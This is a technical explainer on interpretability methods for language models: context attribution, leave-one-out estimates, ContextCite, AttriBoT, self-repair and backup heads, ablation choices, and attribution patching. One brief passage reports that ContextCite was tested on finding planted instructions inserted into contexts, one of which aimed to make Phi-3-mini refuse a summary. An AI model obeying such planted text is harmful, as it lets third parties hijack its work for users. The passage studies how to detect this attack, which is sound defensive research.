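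Both scores can be misleading when the model is confident, because of the same factor of 1 − p that hides the sources of well-learned facts in training data. Suppose the library paragraph raises the probability of "six" from 0.05 to 0.95. The *log-odds*, log(p / (1 − p)), then rise by 5.89, from −2.94 to 2.94. Suppose also that they fall at a constant rate as the paragraph fades. The factor is 0.05 for the intact prompt, so the linear estimate of the drop in log-probability is 0.05 × 5.89, or 0.29. The actual drop is 2.94, ten times as large. If the behaviour being measured were the log-odds, the linear estimate would be exact.

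In a longer answer, a passage that affects only less predictable words, such as "closes", can score higher than the passage that gives the closing time.

### Removing one passage at a time

The leave-one-out effect has neither problem, because it is measured by running the model on the prompt with one part removed. Some researchers discard its sign. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) removes one word at a time and takes the absolute change in the response's average log-probability per token, so a word counts as influential whether it made the response more or less likely.

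Removing one sentence can change the meaning of another. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie.

Holding the answer fixed can also hide some of a passage's effect. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", and a passage in the prompt gives the year of birth. Removing that passage may hardly change the probability of the second sentence, because the first sentence is still there and implies it. That change measures only the passage's direct effect on the second sentence. Measuring the total effect would require letting the model rewrite the first sentence too.

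### Two passages that give the same answer

Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.95 when the prompt contains either or both of two passages, and 0.05 when it contains neither. Removing one passage from the full prompt leaves the probability at 0.95, so both leave-one-out effects are 0.

Another approach is to run the model on all four combinations and fit a linear formula to the results, with one weight per passage. The average probability is 0.95 with the first passage and 0.50 without it, so its weight is 0.45. The second passage gets the same weight.

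| Passages in the prompt | Actual probability | Linear fit to the probability | Linear fit to the log-odds, converted back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 | 1.175 | 0.99 |
| Either one alone | 0.95 | 0.725 | 0.81 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.19 |

The two weights add up to 0.90, the actual effect of removing both passages. But the formula wrongly predicts a drop of 0.45 from removing just one, and it gives the full prompt an impossible probability of 1.175. Fitting the log-odds instead, as ContextCite does, keeps the predictions between 0 and 1, but it gives each passage a weight of 2.94 and so still wrongly predicts a drop from a single removal.

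A reader can't detect this error from the weights alone. Suppose instead that the passages provide separate pieces of evidence, so that the probability is 0.05 with neither, 0.50 with one and 0.95 with both. The log-odds are then −2.94, 0 and 2.94, and the linear fit is exact. Its weights are again 2.94 each, although removing one passage now lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.50.

A linear fit and a derivative at the intact prompt both give one number per passage, and both predict that the passages' effects add up. The derivative is local and describes very small changes to the full prompt, while the fitted weight averages a passage's effect over real prompts in which the other passages are sometimes missing. The linear fit is the same idea as a datamodel, with passages in place of training examples.

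Some fits give more weight to altered inputs that resemble the original, as in LIME, an older method for explaining classifiers. In the extreme case, a fit to only the intact prompt and versions with one part removed reproduces the leave-one-out effects.

As with datamodels, more copies make the fitted weights less useful, because random subsets rarely omit every copy. If any one of five passages is enough to produce the answer, their weights on the probability scale add up to only 0.28, although removing all five would lower the answer's probability by 0.90.

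### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, ContextCite, fits a linear formula without trying every combination:

1. Split the context into parts, usually sentences.
2. Draw random subsets, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
3. Run the model on each subset and record the probability of the original answer, or of one statement in it.
4. Convert the probabilities to log-odds.
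5. Fit a linear formula with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights and sets many of them to zero.

The weights are the attribution scores. LASSO lets the method use fewer runs than there are sentences. If only k of d sentences matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly as k log d. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. The same runs can be reused for every statement in the answer.

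Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three data sets. Two contained questions about Wikipedia text, and the third contained news articles to summarise. One test removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured the drop in log-probability. The other test computed the LDS with random subsets of the context instead of the training data.

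ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat gradient norms, attention weights, text similarity and leave-one-out scores. Attention weights did nearly as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. Gradient × input did worse than the gradient norm, even though it comes closer to estimating the effect of removing part of the prompt.

No method can beat exact leave-one-out scores at finding the single sentence with the largest effect, because these scores directly measure the effect of removing each sentence. They can fail to find the best three or five sentences, because removing one sentence has no effect when another supplies the same information. The LDS somewhat favours ContextCite, because it tests methods on the same kind of random subsets that ContextCite is fitted to.

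ContextCite's LDS was lower when the parts were single words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do, or that an answer may depend on many words at once. They also expect the linear formula to fail when many sources repeat the same information, and recommend checking its predictions on a few removals that were not used to fit it.

They also used ContextCite to look for planted instructions. It ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time, though two of the test sets had only 20 and 22 cases. In one failure, planted text was meant to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise an article, but ContextCite gave the top score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model refused to summarise that article even without the planted text.

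### Cheaper leave-one-out estimates

Liu and colleagues' AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out effects by making the removals themselves cheaper. It combines several shortcuts:

- **Caching.** A token's intermediate values depend only on the tokens before it, so removing the thirtieth passage leaves the values for the first 29 unchanged. Reusing them halves the computation in theory and made it about 1.6 times faster in practice.
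- **Paragraphs first.** AttriBoT removes whole paragraphs, keeps those with the largest effects, and then tests the sentences in this shortened context.
- **A smaller model.** A small model from the same family scores the large model's answer. On one data set, the sentence scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those of a 70-billion-parameter one. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.88.
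- **Pruning.** The small model discards sentences with low scores, and the large model scores the rest.

AttriBoT's techniques together can make calculating leave-one-out effects more than 300 times faster. With Llama 3.1 70B as the large model, AttriBoT identified the sentences with unusually large leave-one-out effects more accurately than gradient norms or attention weights did. It matched ContextCite's accuracy with far less computation, but this comparison favours AttriBoT because ContextCite isn't designed to estimate leave-one-out effects.

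Testing paragraphs first works well if a paragraph's effect is close to the sum of its sentences' effects. The correlation between the two was 0.97, which suggests that sentences in the same paragraph seldom duplicated one another. If two different paragraphs contained copies of a sentence, each paragraph would score zero, so AttriBoT might discard both. If it kept only one, the copy in that paragraph would get a high score despite having no effect in the full prompt.

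Small models may also be less reliable stand-ins than these correlations suggest. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared how removing text affected pairs of models answering yes-or-no questions, and found a median agreement score of 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for single words. Agreement was high on how much a removal changed the models' internal activations, but much lower on whether the change favoured "yes" or "no". Liu and colleagues had an easier task, since they used models from one family and scored the large model's own answer.

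### Adding higher-order terms to the gradient

Liaw and colleagues correct the gradient with second-order terms. They write the effect of removing each token as a Taylor series around the intact prompt, where the gradient gives the first-order terms. The second-order terms lie on the diagonal of a matrix M, which has a row and a column for every token and is too large to compute in full for a long prompt.

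They estimate the diagonal by multiplying M by random vectors. With two tokens and a vector g of random signs, the first entry of Mg multiplied by g₁ is

M₁₁ + M₁₂g₁g₂

The second term is positive as often as negative, so the average over many random vectors is M₁₁. Liaw and colleagues use random complex numbers instead of signs so the method also works for higher orders. They call this procedure *sketching*. They directly measure the few removals whose estimates are least certain.

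Their accuracy guarantee requires *stability*, which means that the coefficients in the series shrink quickly. If ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ is the overall size of the coefficients of order r, then for every B > 0

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ

where α(B) should not grow with the length of the prompt. With B = 4, the limit falls by a factor of four at each order, and stopping after order N leaves an error of at most α(4)/(3 · 4ᴺ). After four orders, this is about 0.0013 · α(4).

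Under this condition, the number of model evaluations needed for an error proportional to ε grows as √log(1/ε)/ε, regardless of the number of tokens in the prompt. Liaw and colleagues prove that no method using the same kind of derivative information can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Ignoring constants, an ε of 0.01 takes about 215 evaluations. This would greatly reduce the number of evaluations for a prompt divided into 10,000 tokens, but not for one divided into forty paragraphs.

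Liaw and colleagues have so far tested the method on a single prompt with 12 short passages, using Llama-3.2-1B. The gradient correctly identified the one passage containing the answer as the most important. They measured that passage's effect directly, then sketched the effects of the other 11. The coefficients shrank over the first four orders, as stability requires, but the answer passage was always present, so the result supports stability only for the irrelevant passages. They call the experiment a proof of concept and note that removing each of the 12 passages in turn might be faster.

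Even a perfect sketch would give each of two redundant passages a score of zero, because it estimates leave-one-out effects.

### Comparisons on more recent models

Few papers from 2025 and 2026 directly compare gradient scores with scores obtained by actually removing parts of the prompt. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes both, but tests them on only seven prompts. *ICE* (2026) compares gradients with attention weights on seven models in six languages. Gradients did better for one model in French (73.4% against 59.6%), while attention did slightly better for another in German (82.7% against 80.4%). The results also depended on how the test removed words.

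*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tests attribution methods, including gradient × input and integrated gradients, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by masking the highest-scoring words. All the existing methods did much worse on film reviews, where many words convey the same sentiment. This fits the two-passage example, since the remaining words can make up for a few masked ones.

Removing parts cumulatively is a better test for redundancy. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces prompt sentences one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, and tracks how quickly the answer's probability falls. If two passages are redundant, replacing the first has no effect, and replacing the second as well has the full effect. A method does well if it ranks both near the top, but leave-one-out may rank both low.

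*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) examines tests that keep each token with a probability set by its attribution score. These tests keep more of the prompt when a method's average score is higher, and that alone can make the method look more accurate.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects to scores from masked prompts because such prompts are unlike the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues raised a similar objection to Shapley values. The mismatch matters less when researchers delete whole sentences, because the remaining text usually still reads normally.

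### When the model already knows the answer

A model's stored knowledge can also compensate for a missing passage. Suppose the chatbot learned the library's closing time in training, so that it would give "six" a probability of 0.90 even without the paragraph. Removing the paragraph then lowers the log-probability of "six" by only 0.05, compared with 2.94 for a model that hadn't learned the closing time.

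Random removals can't expose redundancy between a paragraph and the model's stored knowledge. When two passages are redundant with each other, some random subsets omit both, and ContextCite's fitted weights reflect the resulting drop in the answer's probability. Stored knowledge remains in the parameters whichever passages are removed, so ContextCite also gives the paragraph a low score.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B on cybersecurity documents to give them new knowledge. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, they built a context of six passages, three from those documents and three from documents the models hadn't seen in fine-tuning. They applied ContextCite, AttriBoT and two other methods to each model before and after fine-tuning.

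After fine-tuning, scores fell for the three methods that measure changes in the response's log-probability, but changed only slightly for TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal activations. The rankings changed for all four methods. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement between the two versions of a model was 0.34 to 0.56. The measure gives most weight to the top ranks, and two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.33, so some of the rankings agreed barely more than chance. Fine-tuning may explain part of the change in rankings, since training on unrelated text could also reorder passages with similar scores.

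Trinh and colleagues also adapted each method to label passages as already learned or new. The best accuracy was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. A passage can score low because it is irrelevant or because the model has already learned its content, and the score alone doesn't show which.

Passages were also partly redundant in the models that hadn't had the fine-tuning. For Qwen3 32B, the three passages that the TracLLM method ranked highest alone recovered the whole gain in accuracy from the context. Removing them lost only 44% of that gain, so the other three passages could often replace them.

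Trinh and colleagues treat the low scores as failures because they want a score to reflect whether a passage supports the answer. For someone who wants to shorten the prompt, a low score is correct, since the model would give the same answer without the passage. But the passage may still support the answer, so it would be a mistake to drop it from the evidence shown to a reader.

Running the question without any context shows whether the model can answer it without the passage, but not whether it uses the passage when given it. Changing the passage can help test this. If we changed the answer in the library's paragraph to "seven" and the chatbot then answered "seven", the paragraph would clearly affect the answer, even though deleting it made almost no difference.

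## How networks compensate for a removed component

When a researcher ablates one component of a network, later components may make up for part of the loss. This happens within a single forward pass, without any change to the parameters.

### Reading a component's direct effect

Today's language models are mostly *transformers*. For each token of the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream*. The stream starts as the token's embedding, and every layer adds to it. A layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an *MLP*, a small network of neurons that works on one token at a time. If aˡ and mˡ are the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP in layer l, the stream after that layer is

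zˡ = zˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

After the last layer, a *normalisation* step divides the stream by a measure of its overall size, σ. The model then takes the dot product of the result with a fixed vector u for each token in the vocabulary, which gives that token's logit. If cᵢ is what component i added to the stream, the logit is

(u · c₁ + u · c₂ + ⋯) / σ

If σ is held at its value in the intact run, the logit is a sum with one term per component. The term for component i, u · cᵢ/σ, is its direct effect, and a single forward pass gives the direct effects of all components.

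### Backup heads

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied which name GPT-2 small predicts after openings such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. It gave the correct name (Mary in this example) a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

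Three heads in the late layers, the *name movers*, had the largest positive direct effects. They mostly attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the output. Two other heads, the *negative name movers*, work the same way but lower the logit of the name they attend to.

Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once. They expected this to ruin the model's performance, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now had large direct effects on the answer, and the researchers called the eight with the largest effects *backup name movers*. In the intact model, four of the eight behaved much like weak name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mainly copied John.

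### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of the Chinchilla family. They ablated whole attention or MLP layers while the model completed 1,209 factual statements, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played, and measured the logit of the model's most likely next token. To ablate a layer, they replaced its output with the output it gave on another prompt. They averaged over 15 such replacements because single ones gave noisy results.

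For most layers and prompts, removing a layer lowered the logit by less than that layer's direct effect. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made the direct effect of attention layer 20 grow, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This compensation is called the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLP layers, which lower the logit of the leading token in the intact model, also lowered it less after the ablation.

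In the middle layers, these two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation followed the removed layer's direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line accounted for 92% of the variation between prompts. This fit shows that larger losses draw larger reactions, but it doesn't measure how the reaction grows as one layer is gradually removed on one prompt, which determines the error of a linear estimate.

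The early layers showed the opposite pattern. Their direct effects were close to zero, but removing them had a large total effect because later layers depend on their output. A direct-effect score therefore tends to overstate the effect of ablating a late component and understate the effect of ablating an early one.

### Measuring self-repair head by head

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from factual prompts to ordinary text and from whole layers to single heads. They define self-repair as

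self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. Ablation removes nearly all of it, so the direct effect changes by about −0.5. If the logit changes by only −0.2, the self-repair is about −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the loss.

This test covered models from several families, using a million tokens of text for most of the smaller ones. Many late heads showed self-repair, including heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. No attention head or MLP comes after those heads, so only the normalisation can have caused the repair there.

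Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, because the head's output tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream. The normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which makes all the remaining contributions larger. If S and S′ are the scale factors before and after the ablation, and nothing else reacts, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

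Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale restores 0.19 of the lost 0.5 because it applies to the whole logit, not only to the head's share.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, a figure they describe as a rough guide. The average covers only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. They limited the share on each token to between 0 and 100% because the raw ratios included extreme values.

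Much of the remaining repair came from a few MLP neurons. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda call this *anti-erasure*. When they ablated one late head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the final MLP, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons that compensated most differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens.

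The amount of repair also varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. It was sometimes far smaller than the head's direct effect and sometimes larger, in which case removing a head that had been supporting the correct token raised that token's logit. A researcher therefore couldn't use an average of 60% repair to predict the repair on a particular prompt.

### Two circuits with the same ablation effect

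Anti-erasure and a backup can shrink the effect of an ablation by the same amount. Suppose a component adds 1 to a logit. In one network, a later component subtracts 0.7 for every 1 it receives. In another, the later component does nothing until the first component's output is almost gone, then adds 0.7.

| | Later component subtracts | Later component is a dormant backup |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the intact network | 0.3 | 1 |
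| Output after removing the first component | 0 | 0.7 |
| Direct effect of the first component | 1 | 1 |
| Ablation effect | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Linear estimate, including the later component | 0.3 | 1 |

In both networks, the direct effect is larger than the ablation effect. In the network with the dormant backup, the ablation effect also clearly understates the first component's role, because that component supplied the whole output of 1 before it was removed. But the ablation effect is a fair measure of the component's net contribution in the network with the subtracting component, since only 0.3 reached the output when that network was intact.

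The full derivative misses the dormant component's reaction, as in the earlier model of a late backup. How well a linear estimate predicts the effect of an ablation therefore depends on which kind of compensation real networks have.

### Less repair in larger models

More recent work confirms the compensation but finds that its size depends on the model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, returned to the task with the two names. They removed *retrieval heads*, which play the part of the name movers, and divided the repair exactly into three parts:

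- **Less suppression:** heads that lower the right name's logit, like the negative name movers, lower it less.
- **Backup:** all the other heads and MLP layers change their direct effects.
- **Normalisation:** the final scale factor changes.

In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. The backup response accounted for 0.51 of this and weaker suppression for 0.32, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

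Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. In each one, they considered a removal that took away 0.5 logits of direct effect. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, compensated fully and ended slightly above its original logit difference. In the largest, with 12 billion parameters, the logit difference fell by 0.38, so the model compensated for only about a quarter of the loss.

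One reason is that the larger model has less suppression to release. The suppressing heads lower the logit difference by about 1.1 in the intact 410-million-parameter model, compared with about 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models overshoot in their middle layers and correct the answer later, while large models build up the answer gradually and need less correction. They have not tested this by changing the training.

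The trend comes from one task with templated sentences, so it may not hold for other behaviours. Still, it is risky to assume that a modern model would show the same 5% drop as GPT-2 small.

### Why self-repair happens

Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation comes from *dropout*, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because Chinchilla 7B was trained without it and still compensated for removed components. McGrath and colleagues conjecture, without direct evidence, that training sometimes breaks components by accident, and that this "natural dropout" would favour robustness in the same way.

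Rushing and Nanda also discuss the *iterative inference hypothesis*, in which each layer treats the residual stream as a draft of the answer and reduces the remaining error. If a head fails to copy the name, the information that a name is still missing stays in the stream, and a later head with the same ability copies the name. In support, they report that the backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text. These heads also start copying on the original task when they receive the stream that the name movers normally read. But nothing seems to compensate for the removal of some heads that perform basic pattern-matching, and the hypothesis doesn't easily explain this.

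Self-repair may also be a by-product of ordinary processing. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in intact models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' additions was about −0.2, whereas unrelated directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would have a similarity very close to zero.

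To check that a layer's output caused the next layer's opposition, they scaled the output up and down, and the opposition grew and shrank nearly in proportion. When they removed the output completely, the next layer could add back some of the missing content, mostly in the earlier layers. This would look like self-repair in an ablation, though the same correction also happens when nothing is removed. It can't explain every case of self-repair, since Patrawala and colleagues didn't find it in GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues first saw the backup heads.

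Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue more generally that later components don't switch on when something is missing. They studied how four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues paired every true statement with a similar false one, and changed these neurons' activations in steps from their values on one statement to those on the other.

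They call the position on this scale the *dose*, λ. It is 1 at the statement's own activation, −1 at its partner's, and 0 halfway between them. If a later component were a dormant backup, its contribution to the verdict would stay flat at first and rise once the signal had become weak enough. Ahmad and colleagues instead found approximately straight lines:

contribution = b + γλ

where b and γ are constants for that component (b also depends on whether the statement is true or false). A negative γ means that the component helps the verdict more, or opposes it less, as the core signal weakens. Of 81 later components that the core could affect, 68 had a reliable slope, and it was negative for 52 of them. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The predictions explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

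This is encouraging for linear estimates, because the full derivative already includes compensation that grows linearly. But Ahmad and colleagues chose their 81 components for their effect on words such as "true" and "false", and they studied mainly one task. The response also levelled off at doses beyond −1. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten name-copying and related heads that they could test fitted the pattern, all with negative slopes.

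Ahmad and colleagues present this as the single mechanism behind self-repair, whereas Rushing and Nanda doubted that a single mechanism exists. The two studies also differ on normalisation. It explained at most 4.5% of the later components' responses in the true-or-false task, but Rushing and Nanda's 30% is a share of the removed head's direct effect on ordinary text, so the figures aren't directly comparable. In GPT-2 XL, normalisation supplied about a seventh of the repair for ten heads. Normalisation seems to be a usually minor part of the explanation, and a larger part when the removed head is in the last layers.

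### The choice of replacement value

Researchers usually replace an ablated component's output in one of three ways:

- **Zero ablation** sets the output to zero.
- **Mean ablation** uses the component's average output over a set of reference texts.
- **Resample ablation** uses its output on another text.

Wang and colleagues ablated each head by replacing its output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". This removes the information about which name appears twice but keeps the grammar. They did not set the output to zero because later components may rely on the average output as a constant, and zero ablation gave them noisy results.

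The dose scale shows how much the choice can matter. In an invented case, a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner:

| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 4, the mean of the two | 0 | 0 |
| 5, from another true statement | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | −4 | 4 |

Of these replacement values, only the mean removes the neuron's distinction between true and false. The value from another true statement changes nothing on the true statement and reverses the signal on the false one. Zero produces a "false" signal four times as strong as the original in both cases, so it reverses the signal on the true statement and strengthens it on the false one.

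Mean ablation isn't always neutral either. If another pair has activations of 4.6 and 4.4, replacing both with an overall mean of 4 gives doses of −5 and 5. Ahmad and colleagues found that zero and mean ablation gave different doses to different statements, so part of the variation in self-repair between prompts may come from the ablation itself.

The value that replaces a component's output can also make the rest of the network malfunction. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways an ablation does damage: *deletion*, which removes information that later components need, and *spoofing*, which adds false information. With spoofing, the model treats the text as a different one or ends up with a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Self-repair makes a component look less important than it is, and spoofing has the opposite effect.

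To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average, which they find by gradient descent. They call this *optimal ablation*. On the task with the two names, optimal ablation of the median component did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. Most of the damage measured by those three methods therefore came from the replacement values rather than from the missing information. Optimal ablation doesn't prevent self-repair, though, because later components still react to the constant.

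Zero ablation can also exaggerate the repair. Rushing and Nanda zeroed one last-layer head of Pythia-160M, where only the normalisation could respond, and found that this sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been supporting it. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed. They also warn that some self-repair may just be odd behaviour caused by activations that no real text would produce.

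The problem grows when researchers remove most of the network. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports a test that keeps only the components in a proposed circuit and replaces the activations of all the others. The model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros, but in only 3% when they were activations from other texts. Zeroing everything outside the circuit also removes the components that oppose the prediction, which can raise its logit above its level in the intact model.

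### Freezing the later components

Researchers can measure how much selected later components compensate for an ablated component by holding them at their outputs from the intact run during the ablation. The additional drop in the output, compared with ablation alone, is the amount they had compensated.

Gupta and colleagues did this in the Pythia models after removing about 0.8 logits of direct effect. They chose the later heads whose responses had helped most on a separate set of prompts. The table gives the fall in the logit difference, so a negative number is a rise.

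| Parameters | Direct effect removed | All components free to react | Backup heads frozen | Backup and suppressing heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

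In the two smallest models, freezing both groups made the fall in the output nearly equal to the direct effect removed, so these heads account for almost all the repair. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the backup heads' reaction offset about 0.30 logits of the loss, even though the net change in all the remaining heads' direct effects was only 0.07. Large models may therefore still have active backups, with other components partly cancelling their effect. Gupta and colleagues haven't yet tested this.

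In the three largest models, the fall with both groups frozen was greater than the direct effect removed. Some of the unfrozen components must therefore have added to the damage, probably because they depended on the missing heads or because the frozen activations were inconsistent with the changed ones. Like ablation, freezing part of a network can push it into unnatural states.

### Removing the backups as well

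Joint ablation removes the suspected backups together with the original component. In early tests, Wang and colleagues could remove any single MLP layer of GPT-2 small except the first without much harm to its performance on the task. When they removed all the MLP layers after the first at once, the model could no longer do the task. Someone who had run only the single ablations might have concluded that none of these layers mattered.

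*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) gives a similar result for *induction heads*, which help a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Removing the five clearest induction heads destroyed 3.6% to 63.7% of the gain from this ability, depending on the model. In Pythia-2.8B, removing the whole group of connected heads they belonged to destroyed 97.1%.

That group contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. A control that removed the same number of heads from outside the group destroyed only 2.9% of the gain, which suggests that it matters which heads are removed, not just how many. But a second control, which matched the group's number of heads in each layer, destroyed 90.5%. Half of its heads came from the group itself, because the group fills so much of some layers that no separate set was available. The experiment shows that the ability is spread over many heads,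 but doesn't establish which ones.

The number of possible combinations also makes it hard to know whether a search has found every backup. Wang and colleagues explain the task with a circuit of 26 heads, including the eight backups, which alone reproduces 87% of the logit difference. If the circuit were complete, removing any subset of its heads should have the same effect on the circuit as on the whole model. The circuit passed this test for random subsets and for whole classes of heads, but a step-by-step search for the worst case found subsets whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 logits apart, almost as much as the original logit difference of 3.56.

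## Gradient estimates of component ablations and their corrections

On a 1,024-token prompt, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations that a researcher could replace, according to *AtP*. With so many candidates, researchers usually start with linear estimates and then measure a few components exactly.

### Activation patching and attribution patching

*Activation patching* needs two prompts that differ in one respect. For example, the library's paragraph might give the closing time as "six" in one prompt and "seven" in the other. The behaviour M could be the logit of "six" minus the logit of "seven". The procedure is:

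1. Run the model on the original prompt, and record M and the activation a of each component.
2. Run it on the contrasting prompt, and store each component's activation there, a + δ.
3. Run the original prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the stored one and let all later layers recompute.
4. Subtract the original M from the new one.

The result is the ablation effect of that component, with the contrasting activation as the replacement value:

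M(a + δ) − M(a)

Steps 3 and 4 have to be repeated for every component. *Attribution patching* replaces them with one backward pass through the original run, which gives the gradient of M with respect to every activation. The linear estimate for a component is

∇M(a) · δ

The choice of M matters more here than in activation patching. Some researchers use the KL divergence between the original output distribution and the new one. Syed, Rager and Conmy point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) that this divergence is zero in the original run and never negative, so the original run is a minimum. The gradient there is zero, which makes every estimate zero, however large the actual effects are. A logit difference avoids this problem.

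A component may also raise M on one prompt and lower it on another. *AtP* averages the absolute values of the estimates over the prompt pairs so that these opposite effects don't cancel.

### Reactions at their starting strength

Attribution patching includes the reactions of later layers, but only at their strength in the original run. Suppose that a component's activation is a single number a, which adds ua to the output directly, while the later components add r(a). Then

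measured effect = uδ + r(a + δ) − r(a)

linear estimate = uδ + r′(a)δ

The two differ only if the later components' sensitivity changes between a and a + δ, as a dormant backup's does. Researchers have to find out by experiment how much this matters in real networks.

### Two comparisons with exact patching

Syed and colleagues compared the two methods on a small transformer that completes documentation for Python functions. They patched *edges*, the connections between components. Patching an edge changes what a single later component receives from an earlier one.

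The estimates were only weakly related to the measured effects (R² = 0.27). The fitted line had a slope of 0.531, so Syed and colleagues conclude that attribution patching overestimates the size of effects by about a factor of two.

This doesn't mean that halving every estimate would correct them. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation here is √0.27, or 0.52, so the estimates and the measured effects must have had almost the same spread. Fitting the estimates to the measured effects instead would give a slope of 0.27/0.531, or about 0.51. Edges with large estimates therefore tended to have smaller effects than estimated, but the estimates also tended to be too small for edges with large effects.

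For an edge with one of the most extreme estimates, Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from its original value to the contrasting one. The logit difference rose steeply at first and then flattened, ending slightly above its original value. Because this curve is concave, its starting slope overestimates the effect of the full replacement. The other outliers they examined showed the same pattern.

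On two of three tasks, keeping the edges with the largest estimates still recovered previously known circuits better than ACDC, an automated search that uses activation patching. On the documentation task, selecting edges by gradients and then running ACDC on the remaining edges worked better than using gradients alone.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) made a more recent comparison in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, using GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, two robot-control models that produce movements from camera images and a written instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instructions, for instance by swapping "left" and "right", and patched the attention output of selected layers. The behaviour they measured was the error in the predicted movement.

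In GR00T N1.7, the estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the measured effects. In π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, not significantly different from zero (p = 0.49), and the rank correlation was 0.097. Most of the estimates for π0.5 were too small. When the altered word was a direction, some also had the wrong sign. In four layers, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects were between −0.05 and −0.35. Leaving out the directional changes raised the rank correlation only to 0.25.

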